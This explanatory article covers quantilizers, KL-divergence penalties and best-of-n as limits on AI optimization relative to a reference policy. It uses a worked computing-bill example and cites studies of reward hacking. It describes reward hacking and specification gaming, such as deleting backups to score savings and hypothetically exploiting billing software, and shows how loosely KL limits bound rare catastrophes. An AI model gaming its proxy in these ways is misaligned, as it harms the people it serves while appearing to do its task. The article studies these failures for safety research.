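# Why limits on AI optimization set relative to a reference policy can grow riskier as the reference improves

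## What does it mean to limit an AI relative to a reference policy?

A relative limit restricts how far an AI system's behaviour may depart from a known way of behaving, called the reference policy (some researchers write "base policy" or "base distribution"). AI safety theorists have proposed relative limits as a way to get useful work out of a powerful system without having it pursue its goal to an extreme. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT routinely use them in training, rewarding the model for answers that people like and subtracting a penalty as it drifts away from an earlier version of itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the shared idea in its title.

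### An example: cutting a computing bill

Suppose a firm asks an AI system to cut its monthly computing bill. The system can read the accounts and send commands to the firm's rented servers. On a given morning, it faces a particular situation, such as which machines are running and which disks are full, and can choose among several actions. It could shut down idle machines, move old files to cheaper storage, switch suppliers, or delete the backups.

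A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A human administrator has a policy even if nobody has written it down. For example, there might be a 30 percent chance that the administrator starts with the idle machines, and a one in 10,000 chance that they delete the backups. A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the next action is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) treats a network that composes melodies as a policy in the same way, where the notes so far are the situation and the next note is the action.

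The firm also needs a way to score actions, and the obvious score is how many dollars an action takes off next month's bill. This score is a proxy objective, meaning that it captures only part of what the firm wants. The firm also wants to keep its backups, security logs and customers' archived files, but these appear on the bill only as expenses, so deleting the backups scores very well. An action's hidden cost is the harm it does that the proxy objective doesn't count.

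The proxy works fine for ordinary actions. Most things an administrator would think of doing to lower a bill are harmless, and among those, bigger savings are mostly better. But a system that searches millions of plans for the cheapest one will tend to pick a plan that throws away something valuable, because that is a good way to save money. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote Goodhart's law, the adage for this problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

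*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several cases of real systems doing this. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points kept driving in a small circle, hitting the same boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved long legs and fell over.

Asking the system for less doesn't obviously help. The firm could say "cut the bill by 20 percent and then stop", but the first plan the system finds that meets the target may be to delete the backups. Taylor et al. (2016), in an agenda of open problems in AI alignment, make the same point about a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips, which might use every resource it has to make sure it did. They also observe that many AI systems optimize mildly only because they lack the resources and ability to do otherwise, a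 protection that weakens as the systems improve.

### Staying near behaviour that people know

The firm can also learn from its administrators' record. If they have been cutting bills for years and the firm is still in business, then it has been able to bear whatever harm their policy does on average, even though nobody has listed the hidden costs or inspected every action. Some of that reassurance may carry over to an AI system whose policy stays close to theirs. This requires only a fairly narrow kind of trust, since Cohen and colleagues assume that the people being imitated avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, but not that they are skilled or correct in other ways.

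*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple without examining any, but someone who picks whichever apple scores highest on a flawed test of quality might get the rotten one.

An AI system that picked purely at random from the administrators' behaviour would be safe, but it would cut bills only about as well as they do. The methods below all try to do somewhat better than the reference while staying near it.

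**Choosing from the top fraction.** Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the reference policy's actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random among those, in proportion to how likely each was under the reference. With q at 0.01, this is like collecting 1,000 plans that administrators might have put forward, sorting them by savings, and picking one of the best ten at random. The administrators' policy had a one in 10,000 chance of deleting the backups. If that action ranks in the top 1 percent, the quantilizer has a one in 100 chance of taking it, whereas a system that maximized savings might take it every time. As Carey notes, a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy would. This limit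 is a likelihood-ratio cap, and Taylor's guarantees about average harm depend on it.

With **best-of-n**, the system draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy objective and keeps the one that scores highest. For a language model, this takes no further training, only more computation each time the model is used. A larger n means stronger optimization for the proxy. With 100 plans from the administrators' policy, the chance that at least one would delete the backups is again about one in 100. With 60,000 plans, the largest batch that Gao and colleagues tried, the batch would almost certainly include such a plan, and the system would choose it if it scored highest.

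**Training with a KL penalty.** Best-of-n leaves the reference as it is and filters its output; training changes the probabilities themselves. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave the model a modified reward for each output y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this formula, r is the proxy score, π is the new policy being trained and ρ is the reference. The logarithm is zero when both policies give the output the same probability, and it grows as the new policy makes the output more likely than the reference did. The average of this log ratio over the new policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the reference. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a large β as penalizing drift strongly and a small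 one as permitting more aggressive pursuit of reward. The penalty discourages drift but doesn't forbid it, so the policy can still make an unlikely output much more likely if the score is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

Developers can also set a target for the total divergence and adjust the penalty weight β to meet it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some runs, raising β when the divergence rose above the target and lowering it when the divergence fell below. A KL budget likewise fixes the total divergence, counting everything the policy does over a whole task.

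### Nats and bits

KL divergence is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. One bit corresponds to a doubling of probability, and one nat to multiplying it by about 2.718, so one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| How many times likelier an output becomes | Log ratio in nats | Log ratio in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 403 | 6 | 8.7 |
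| 22,026 | 10 | 14.4 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each output it keeps 100 times as likely as it was under the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference is 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 outputs and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000. A divergence of 10 nats therefore represents a great deal of selection, even though the number looks small.

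A large divergence from the reference policy can also build up from small changes to each token. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats when they trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, and each continuation was 24 tokens long. That is roughly 0.4 nats per token, equivalent to making each chosen token about one and a half times as likely as before.

### How a pretrained model became the usual reference

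Developers use a pretrained language model as the reference policy largely because they can read its probabilities directly, whereas nobody can write down an administrator's policy as a table of probabilities. In pretraining, the training program runs a neural network through an enormous amount of text and adjusts it to give higher probability to whichever token comes next. The resulting policy writes more or less as its sources wrote. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

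Jaques and colleagues combined the two stages for music. They trained a network to predict the next note in existing melodies and kept a fixed copy of it as the reference. They then rewarded a second network for following rules of music theory and penalized it for moving away from the copy. They did this because hand-made rewards are often incomplete and "cannot be fully trusted". The rules cover only part of what makes a good tune, and the copy supplies much of the rest.

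Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, using a reward model trained on people's choices among four possible texts. They write that the penalty keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the story task, the penalty also helped define the goal. Raters judged style, and the researchers relied on closeness to the reference to keep the text coherent and on topic.

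The reference policy was always used partly because it is already competent. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reference is a copy of the initial model because that model is "already a highly capable LLM". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that KL distance to a reference is still the most popular control on optimization as of 2026. The reference is usually an instruction-tuned model, meaning a pretrained model further trained to follow instructions, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

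The failures Lambert has in mind are failures of quality: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer. The fact that the penalty prevents them is decent evidence that staying near a reference preserves the reference's strengths, but much weaker evidence that staying near it would stop a capable system from doing serious damage.

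### Relative limits and absolute ceilings

The bill-cutting system could be given a relative limit, such as "no action may become more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference". Quantiles and KL budgets are also relative limits. It could instead be given an absolute ceiling, which limits resources, effects or probability of harm without referring to a reference policy, such as "spend at most 100 dollars".

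The two rules require different information to enforce. The 100-times rule requires only the probabilities that two policies give to an action, so nobody has to know what the action would do. Its great attraction is that it therefore applies to hidden harms that nobody thought of. The 100-dollar rule requires measuring the quantity it names, and it limits nothing else. The system could delete the backups and stay well under 100 dollars, because deleting them costs almost nothing. However, the 100-dollar limit stays the same when the firm installs a new model, while the 100-times limit changes whenever the reference does.

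*Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on AI alignment, draws a related distinction between mild optimization and low impact, using the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car reasonably well and stops, without straining for a slightly higher score. A low-impact system tries to leave the rest of the world as it was. A system can have either property without the other. A plan that took little effort to find might still cover galaxies in pink cars, and a system straining to push its measured impact to zero may find a flaw in the measure. The entry treats quantilizing as an approach to mildness, and recommends that an AI be both mild and low-impact.

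### Whose behaviour is the reference?

Early proposals based the reference policy on human behavior. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the quantilizer, suggests using the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Carey used recordings of people playing simple games. Choosing a reference was still difficult. Taylor et al. call it the main problem with quantilizers, because the reference has to be good enough that an action picked at random from its top 1 percent will probably do the job, and harmless enough that an action picked at random from all of it is safe.

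Training practice has since settled on using models as the reference, and those models keep getting more capable. An administrator might have one chance in a billion of finding a flaw in the supplier's billing software and using it to get free computing. A very capable model might have one chance in 1,000. Under the same 100-times rule, the permitted chance is one in ten million with the administrator as the reference and one in ten with the model. But the capable model may also be far less likely to delete the backups by mistake, and it may need less optimization to cut the bill well. What does a fixed relative limit still protect against when the reference is highly capable, and when does the remaining danger grow or shrink?

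## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the hidden costs are. Jessica Taylor proved this, and also that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. Both proofs are short and show what the guarantee depends on.

### The definition

Take one situation with a finite list of possible actions. Write ρ(a) for the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and r(a) for that action's proxy score. Choose a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. The following steps give the quantilizer's policy, Q:

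1. Sort the actions from the highest proxy score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list adding up the reference probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. Give every action above that point the probability ρ(a)/q. Give the action at that point whatever probability is left, and give the actions below it none.

With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the reference. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions the reference sometimes takes.

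### The bound on hidden cost

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. Actions above the cut-off become exactly 1/q times as likely, and actions below it get zero probability, so only the action at the cut-off, b, needs checking. Let S be the total reference probability of the actions above b. The quantilizer gives those actions a total probability of S/q, which leaves (q − S)/q for b. The running total of reference probability reaches q at b, so S + ρ(b) is at least q, and q − S is at most ρ(b). Therefore Q(b) ≤ ρ(b)/q.

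Now let c(a) be any cost function that is never negative. Multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ρ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the reference policy's expected cost. The argument doesn't use the proxy score, so the bound holds even if the proxy ranks the most harmful actions highest. The argument does require costs to be nonnegative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

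### Why no other policy with this guarantee scores higher

Any other policy π with the same guarantee must obey the same likelihood-ratio cap as the quantilizer. The guarantee is that, for every non-negative cost function, π's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's. For any action a, one such function assigns a cost of 1 to a and 0 to everything else. Under that function, π's expected cost is π(a) and the reference's is ρ(a), so π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q.

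It remains to find the policy under that cap with the highest expected proxy score. If π gives a high-scoring action less than its cap allows, while giving some probability to a lower-scoring action, then moving probability from the lower to the higher raises the expected score. The best policy therefore fills the highest-scoring action up to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until it has no probability left. That policy is the quantilizer. (If several actions have equal scores, other policies may tie with it.)

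One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, considers this second theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because ordinary language-model training already keeps policies near a reference. On this reading, quantilizing suits a developer who can specify a safe policy but knows nothing about the costs except that they are never negative, while a developer who knows more can often do better.

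### A worked example

The table gives invented figures for ten actions that the bill-cutting system from the previous section might take, with q = 0.1.

| Action | Saving ($) | Hidden cost ($) | Reference probability | Quantilizer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 9,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Turn off security logging | 7,000 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Switch suppliers | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 19% |
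| Renegotiate the contract | 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 30% |
| Move old files to cheaper storage | 4,000 | 0 | 15% | 50% |
| Rent smaller machines | 3,000 | 500 | 20% | 0 |
| Shut down idle machines | 2,000 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Compress files | 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Remove duplicate files | 500 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

The first four actions have a total reference probability of 5 percent, which is below the 10 percent cutoff, so the quantilizer makes each ten times as likely. Moving old files takes the running total past 10 percent, so it gets the remaining half of the quantilizer's probability. The next table gives the expected results in dollars for several values of q.

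| q | Saving | Hidden cost | Most hidden cost the theorem allows | Saving minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the reference) | 2,221 | 409 | 409 | 1,812 |
| 0.4 | 3,678 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2,656 |
| 0.2 | 4,356 | 1,545 | 2,045 | 2,811 |
| 0.1 | 4,712 | 3,090 | 4,090 | 1,622 |
| 0.05 | 5,424 | 6,180 | 8,180 | −756 |

At q = 0.1 the quantilizer saves more than twice as much as the administrators, and its hidden cost is within the bound, but the firm ends up slightly worse off than if it had copied the administrators. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses this comparison to define reward hacking as true performance below that of the reference. The firm might not notice for a long time, because 99 percent of the quantilizer's choices are harmless or nearly so. About two thirds of its expected hidden cost comes from a one in 1,000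 chance of deleting the backups.

Choosing q is therefore difficult. If q is too large, the quantilizer picks mostly mediocre actions, and if q is too small, a dangerous share of the actions it picks from is harmful. The best value here is 0.2, but the firm would need the hidden-cost column to work that out. If every high-scoring action were harmful, no q would give both a high score and safety, and the firm would need a better proxy.

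An agent could instead choose among all actions that score within 10 percent of the best, which would exclude mediocre actions. In this example, that agent would always delete the backups, because no other action scores that high.

Another commenter on the introductory post suggests skipping the very top and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. If the firm skipped only the top 0.1 percent of the reference's behaviour and quantilized over the next 10 percent, it would still save $4,680, and the hidden cost would fall from $3,090 to $190. But this works only because the worst harms in the table are at the very top. If they were slightly lower down, skipping the top would give up some savings without preventing any harm, so this doesn't improve on Taylor's guarantee.

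### How large is the reference's own cost?

The theorem caps the quantilizer's expected cost at 1/q times the reference's, but it does not limit the reference's own cost. If the reference has a probability c of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's probability is at most c/q. When c and q are both one in 10,000, that bound is 100 percent and gives no protection. *Recursive Quantilizers II* argues that this could easily happen on a hard task, where the reference produces catastrophes more often than it produces the rare outputs that are good enough to use. The reference then has to supply most of the safety and most of the ability.

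An administrator's clean record is also weak evidence that a quantilizer would be safe. Suppose administrators have made 10,000 similar, independent decisions without a disaster. By a standard statistical rule, this shows with 95 percent confidence that their disaster rate is below about three in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could still have a 3 percent chance of disaster on each decision. Showing with the same confidence that its chance is below one in 10,000 would take about three million decisions without a disaster. The calculation also has to start again whenever the reference changes, since a more capable reference may have a very different expected cost.

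*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set the cap from data when people can record the harm. The user chooses how much risk is tolerable. The method then takes the safe policy's past actions, labelled by whether they broke a rule, and weights each by how much more likely the new policy is to take it. Before anyone runs the new policy, this gives an estimate of how often it would break the rule. The method starts with a tight cap, loosens it gradually and includes a margin for error, because picking the loosest cap that looks safe would favour caps whose risk happened to be understated in the data.

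Tests of the method covered medical question answering, choosing which data to collect next, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that were impossible to make. So a likelihood-ratio cap can meet a stated risk tolerance, at least when the environment stays the same and the harm appears in the records. The method can't set a cap for harms that nobody has thought to record, and those were the main reason for wanting a relative limit.

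### When harms and benefits cancel

The reference's average result can also look harmless because large benefits offset equally large harms. Suppose administrators choose equally often between two file layouts. One will eventually save the firm a million dollars by making a crash recoverable, and the other will cost it a million. Nobody knows about these effects, which cancel on average. If the harmful layout is slightly cheaper, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose it every time. The expected harm doubles from $500,000 to $1 million, which is the most the theorem allows. But the offsetting benefit is gone, so the firm's expected result from these hidden effects falls from zero to a loss of a million dollars.

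Taylor asked whether most ordinary actions might be like this. An ordinary action may turn out very good or very bad through long chains of small consequences, and a superintelligent system might be able to predict which. MIRI's announcement lists the problem among the quantilizer's known weaknesses.

How much it matters probably depends on why an action scores well. If next month's savings are unrelated to an action's distant consequences, then selecting for savings should keep about as many hidden benefits as hidden harms. The danger is greater when the savings come from giving up the benefit. For example, spare copies of files cost money but make it possible to recover from a crash, so a system that selects for savings will tend to delete them.

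### When copying or maximizing is better

Carey's analysis shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on what the hidden effects can be. In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, an action's true performance is its proxy score plus an unknown implicit reward, which can be positive or negative. The only thing known about the implicit reward is that its average over the human demonstrations is at least −k. This assumption reflects the idea that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will usually show them in practice. Carey then asks which policy performs best in the worst case.

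| What the implicit reward can be | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive, with no limit on harm | A quantilizer | Its expected proxy score − k/q |
| Harm of at most m, with no limit on benefit | Maximizing or copying, whichever guarantees more | The higher of: best proxy score − m; reference's expected proxy score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Copying exactly | Reference's expected proxy score − k |

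The first row is Taylor's setting. In the bill-cutting example k is $409, and a firm that knew only this figure about hidden costs would choose q = 0.4, which guarantees it $2,656. Carey also extends this case to hidden benefits of up to B per action, which lowers the guarantee by a further B(1 − q)/q. With B at a million dollars, q at 0.5 and k at zero, this reduction is a million dollars, the same as the loss in the storage example.

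In the second row, the worst possible action does only limited damage. If nothing the system did could cost the firm more than $1,000, plain maximizing would guarantee at least $8,000. The quantilizer with q = 0.05 would guarantee at most $5,424, its expected saving before any hidden cost. Copying is better when m is large, because the reference's results may depend on a few actions with enormous hidden benefits. A policy between maximizing and copying gets a mixture of their worst cases, so it can't beat the better of the two.

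If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from the reference can be ruinous. A policy that differs from the reference must take some action more often and another less often. If the first action does enormous harm and the second brings a benefit that offsets it under the reference, the reference's average stays the same while the new policy's can be arbitrarily bad. Unlimited harms and benefits seem the most realistic assumption for a system acting freely in the world, and under that assumption a quantilizer with q below 1 guarantees nothing. Quantilizing makes more sense for narrow tasks, where it is reasonable to expect surprises to be mostly bad.

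### Tests on games and simulations

The direct tests of quantilizers are old and small. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a test on a 25-square grid. One corrupt square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four good squares were worth 0.9. The quantilizer picked at random among squares whose displayed reward was above a threshold. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, settled on the corrupt square and earned a true reward of at most 0.03 per step. The quantilizer earned between 0.67 and 0.77 with four good squares. With one, it earned between 0.05 and 0.38, and it did worst at the threshold the theory recommended. The theory assumed that high-reward squares were plentiful, which was false with only one good square.

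Carey's 2019 experiments used human demonstrations instead. Each of the three tasks had a proxy that a program could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get over a hill as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. Carey had 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot has to move forward without falling, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
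- Video Pinball used the game's own score as the proxy, and the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. This task had 380 demonstrations.

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to imitate them. The values of q ranged from 0.5 to 0.01. Carey compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

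The quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on true performance in all three tasks, but they did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The Video Pinball result is awkward for the theory because that was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied.

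Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the reference, and that the networks imitated those imperfectly. There were also few samples, since the top 1 percent of 380 pinball games is about four games. So the experiments are decent evidence that quantilizing beats maximizing a bad proxy, but they show little reliable gain over copying people.

Later work has mostly tested related limits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference policy, and limits departure from that policy using chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence averages the likelihood ratio, while KL divergence averages its logarithm, so chi-squared penalizes a thousandfold increase in an action's probability much more heavily. In simulated tasks with exploitable proxies, the chi-squared limit often gave higher true reward than a KL limit and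 was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. It worked best when it covered how often the two policies reached each situation as well as what they did there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* maximizes the worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation to the proxy. This is close to Taylor's approach of guarding against every possible cost function, but it assumes more about the proxy and less about the direction of the hidden effects.

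### Where could a trusted reference come from?

The simplest reference is a model trained to predict what a careful person would do. But a very accurate predictor of one person may leave little to select from. Suppose it gives a 99.9 percent chance that the administrator will shut down idle machines this morning. Even if every alternative scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will still shut down idle machines at least 90 percent of the time. A smaller q would make the alternatives more likely, but the last 0.1 percent of the prediction may consist mostly of the model's errors, which nobody has reason to trust.

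One response is that people often fail to take an action because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. A developer could therefore ask what the administrator would do if the options came in a different order, or if some random words had just come to mind, and combine the answers. The combined answers would cover a wider range of actions, but some of these changes would also make the decisions worse. For example, an administrator who has been awake for 20 hours will have many new ideas about how to cut the bill, and some will involve deleting backups.

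A quantilizer has to choose among high-scoring options in proportion to their probabilities under the reference, rather than equally. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* worries that a superintelligent system could add thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous plan. If the reference supplies the probabilities, this doesn't make the plan more likely to be chosen, because the variations share the small probability that the reference gave it. If the system chooses equally among everything that scores well, the objection is right. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* makes the same point about choosing equally among high-reward policies, which may just be different routes to the same square with a corrupted reward.

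A pretrained language model's outputs vary widely because it learned from the writing of millions of people. Commenters on the introductory post describe how to build a quantilizer from one. They would draw many outputs, use a reward model to estimate the score that marks the top fraction, and then keep drawing until an output exceeds that score. One commenter would use a base model, before any reinforcement learning, if the developer trusts it to predict the safe distribution correctly. Another notes that these models are also trained on a great deal of fiction, which can skew their predictions of what a person would do. For example, a character in a thriller might delete backups more often than a real person would.

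## What does a limit on KL divergence guarantee?

A limit on KL divergence bounds how likely any bad event can become, but the bound is very loose for rare events. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, an event with a one in a million chance under the reference policy can reach a probability of about 76 percent. A likelihood-ratio cap of e^10, or about 22,000, would limit the same event to 2.2 percent. KL divergence is looser because it averages the log-likelihood ratio over actions, so a policy can make one action far more likely while its overall divergence stays moderate.

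### The best policy under a KL penalty

Averaged over everything a policy π does, the penalized reward that Ziegler and colleagues used becomes this objective:

J(π) = E_π[r(a)] − β · KL(π‖ρ)

Here E_π[r(a)] is the policy's average proxy score, ρ is the reference policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is:

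π*(a) = ρ(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each action's reference probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula gives r(a) = β · ln[Z · π*(a)/ρ(a)]. Substituting this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

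J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for whole sequences of actions, so the result covers agents as well as single answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that the best policy has the same form when a KL budget replaces the penalty. The size of the budget then determines β.

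Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the score is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. A quantilizer can be read the same way, but with all-or-nothing evidence, since it conditions the reference on the action being in the top fraction q. The Bayesian reading also separates two ways to fail. The target π* may be a bad policy, or training may produce a policy far from π*.

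It also shows how a high score can overcome a low prior. Between any two actions, the new odds are the old odds times exp(difference in score/β). If β is $1,000 in the bill-cutting example, an extra $13,800 of savings cancels odds of about a million to one against an action. The next table applies the formula to the ten actions from the previous section and compares the result with the quantilizer's.

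| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Expected saving ($) | Chance of deleting the backups | Expected hidden cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 0 | 2,221 | 0.01% | 409 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 4,712 | 0.1% | 3,090 |
| Best policy with β = $1,000 | 1.21 | 4,573 | 2.8% | 59,878 |

The KL-penalized policy has a smaller KL divergence from the administrators' policy than the quantilizer does, and it saves slightly less. But it deletes the backups 28 times as often, and its expected hidden cost is 19 times as high. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so it can multiply the top action's probability by at most ten. The KL-penalized policy uses the size of the score, so the $9,000 saved by deleting the backups raises that action's probability much more.

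A bounded score limits how much more likely an action can become. Savings in the example run from zero to $9,000, so Z is at least 1 and no action can become more than e^9, or about 8,100, times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This cap on the likelihood ratio is weak, and it loosens exponentially as β falls.

### How likely can one bad event become?

Suppose that an event has probability p under the reference and probability s under the new policy, which has a KL budget of K nats. The event could be one action or any collection of actions, such as everything that destroys the backups. Group all outcomes into two, "the event happens" and "it doesn't". Grouping discards detail, so it can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. For two outcomes, *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) gives the standard formula, which here has to be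 at most K:

s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln[(1 − s)/(1 − p)] ≤ K

When p is tiny, nearly all of the left side comes from s · ln(1/p). The terms that depend only on s, s · ln s + (1 − s) · ln(1 − s), add up to between −0.69 and 0, and the remaining term is positive and negligible. So s is at most (K + 0.69)/ln(1/p), or roughly K/ln(1/p).

Now take K = 10 and p = one in a million:

1. ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, so the rough figure is 10/13.8, or 72 percent.
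2. For the exact figure, try s = 0.763 in the two-outcome formula. The first term is 0.763 × ln(763,000) = 10.33, and the second is 0.237 × ln(0.237) = −0.34. They add up to 9.99, just inside the budget, so the limit is about 76 percent.
3. A likelihood-ratio cap of e^10 is a cap of 22,026. Multiplying by one in a million gives 2.2 percent.

A policy can reach the 76 percent if it behaves exactly as the reference would whenever it doesn't cause the event. When the event happens, the log ratio is 13.5 nats, well over 10. The rest of the time it is −1.4, because the policy takes each ordinary action less often than the reference does, and this brings the average down to 10.

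At small budgets, a KL limit looks worse compared with a cap on the probability ratio. A KL budget of 1 nat lets an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy happen 9.5 percent of the time, while a ratio cap of e^1 lets it happen 2.7 times in a million.

The bound also falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the reference. If the reference probability drops from one in a million to one in a billion, the probability permitted by 10 nats only drops from 76 to 52 percent. As a result, the reference's expected hidden cost isn't enough to limit the new policy's under a KL budget, whereas Taylor's theorem gives such a limit for quantilizers. Suppose one reference has a one in a million chance of doing a million dollars of damage, and another has a one in a billion chance of doing a billion dollars. Both have an expected cost of one dollar. A cap of 22,026 on the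 probability ratio limits the new policy's expected cost to $22,026 for both. A budget of 10 nats permits $763,000 with the first reference and $516 million with the second, and the figure grows without limit as the damage becomes larger and rarer with the reference's expected cost held at one dollar.

All of this assumes that p is known. If the reference is a model trained to imitate people, p is the model's probability, not the people's. This difference matters to Cohen and colleagues' argument.

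### The KL divergence of quantilizers and best-of-n

A quantilizer makes every action it keeps 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q). The divergence is lower when an action straddles the cut-off, which is why the quantilizer in the table has a divergence of 1.75 nats instead of ln(10), or about 2.3. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities. This also keeps every action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

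Researchers long treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence for best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Always returning the better output doubles its probability, so the KL divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however many samples the system draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, which is normal for long texts.

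Best-of-n also has a likelihood-ratio cap, because it can return an output only if that output is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the output's reference probability. The exact probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derive give the same cap of n. For an output y, let F be the chance that a random reference output scores no higher than y, and let G be the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have equal scores, best-of-n returns y with probability F^n − G^n, which equals y's reference probability, (F − G), times a sum of n terms that are each at most 1.

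So best-of-n has the same guarantee on expected hidden cost as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a quantilizer samples from the top 1 in 22,026 of the reference's behaviour, and an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference has at most a 2.2 percent chance. Best-of-n reaches 10 nats at about 59,900 samples, and the same event then has a 5.8 percent chance if it scores highest. A policy trained to 10 nats with reinforcement learning could have a 76 percent chance of causing it. A developer who knows only the KL divergence can't tell these policies apart.

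In practice, there is little reason to draw that many samples. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a fresh sample from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time. They also find very good trade-offs between quality and divergence with n below 1,000.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A score has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar example. A normal distribution has a light tail, and values ten standard deviations above its average essentially never occur.

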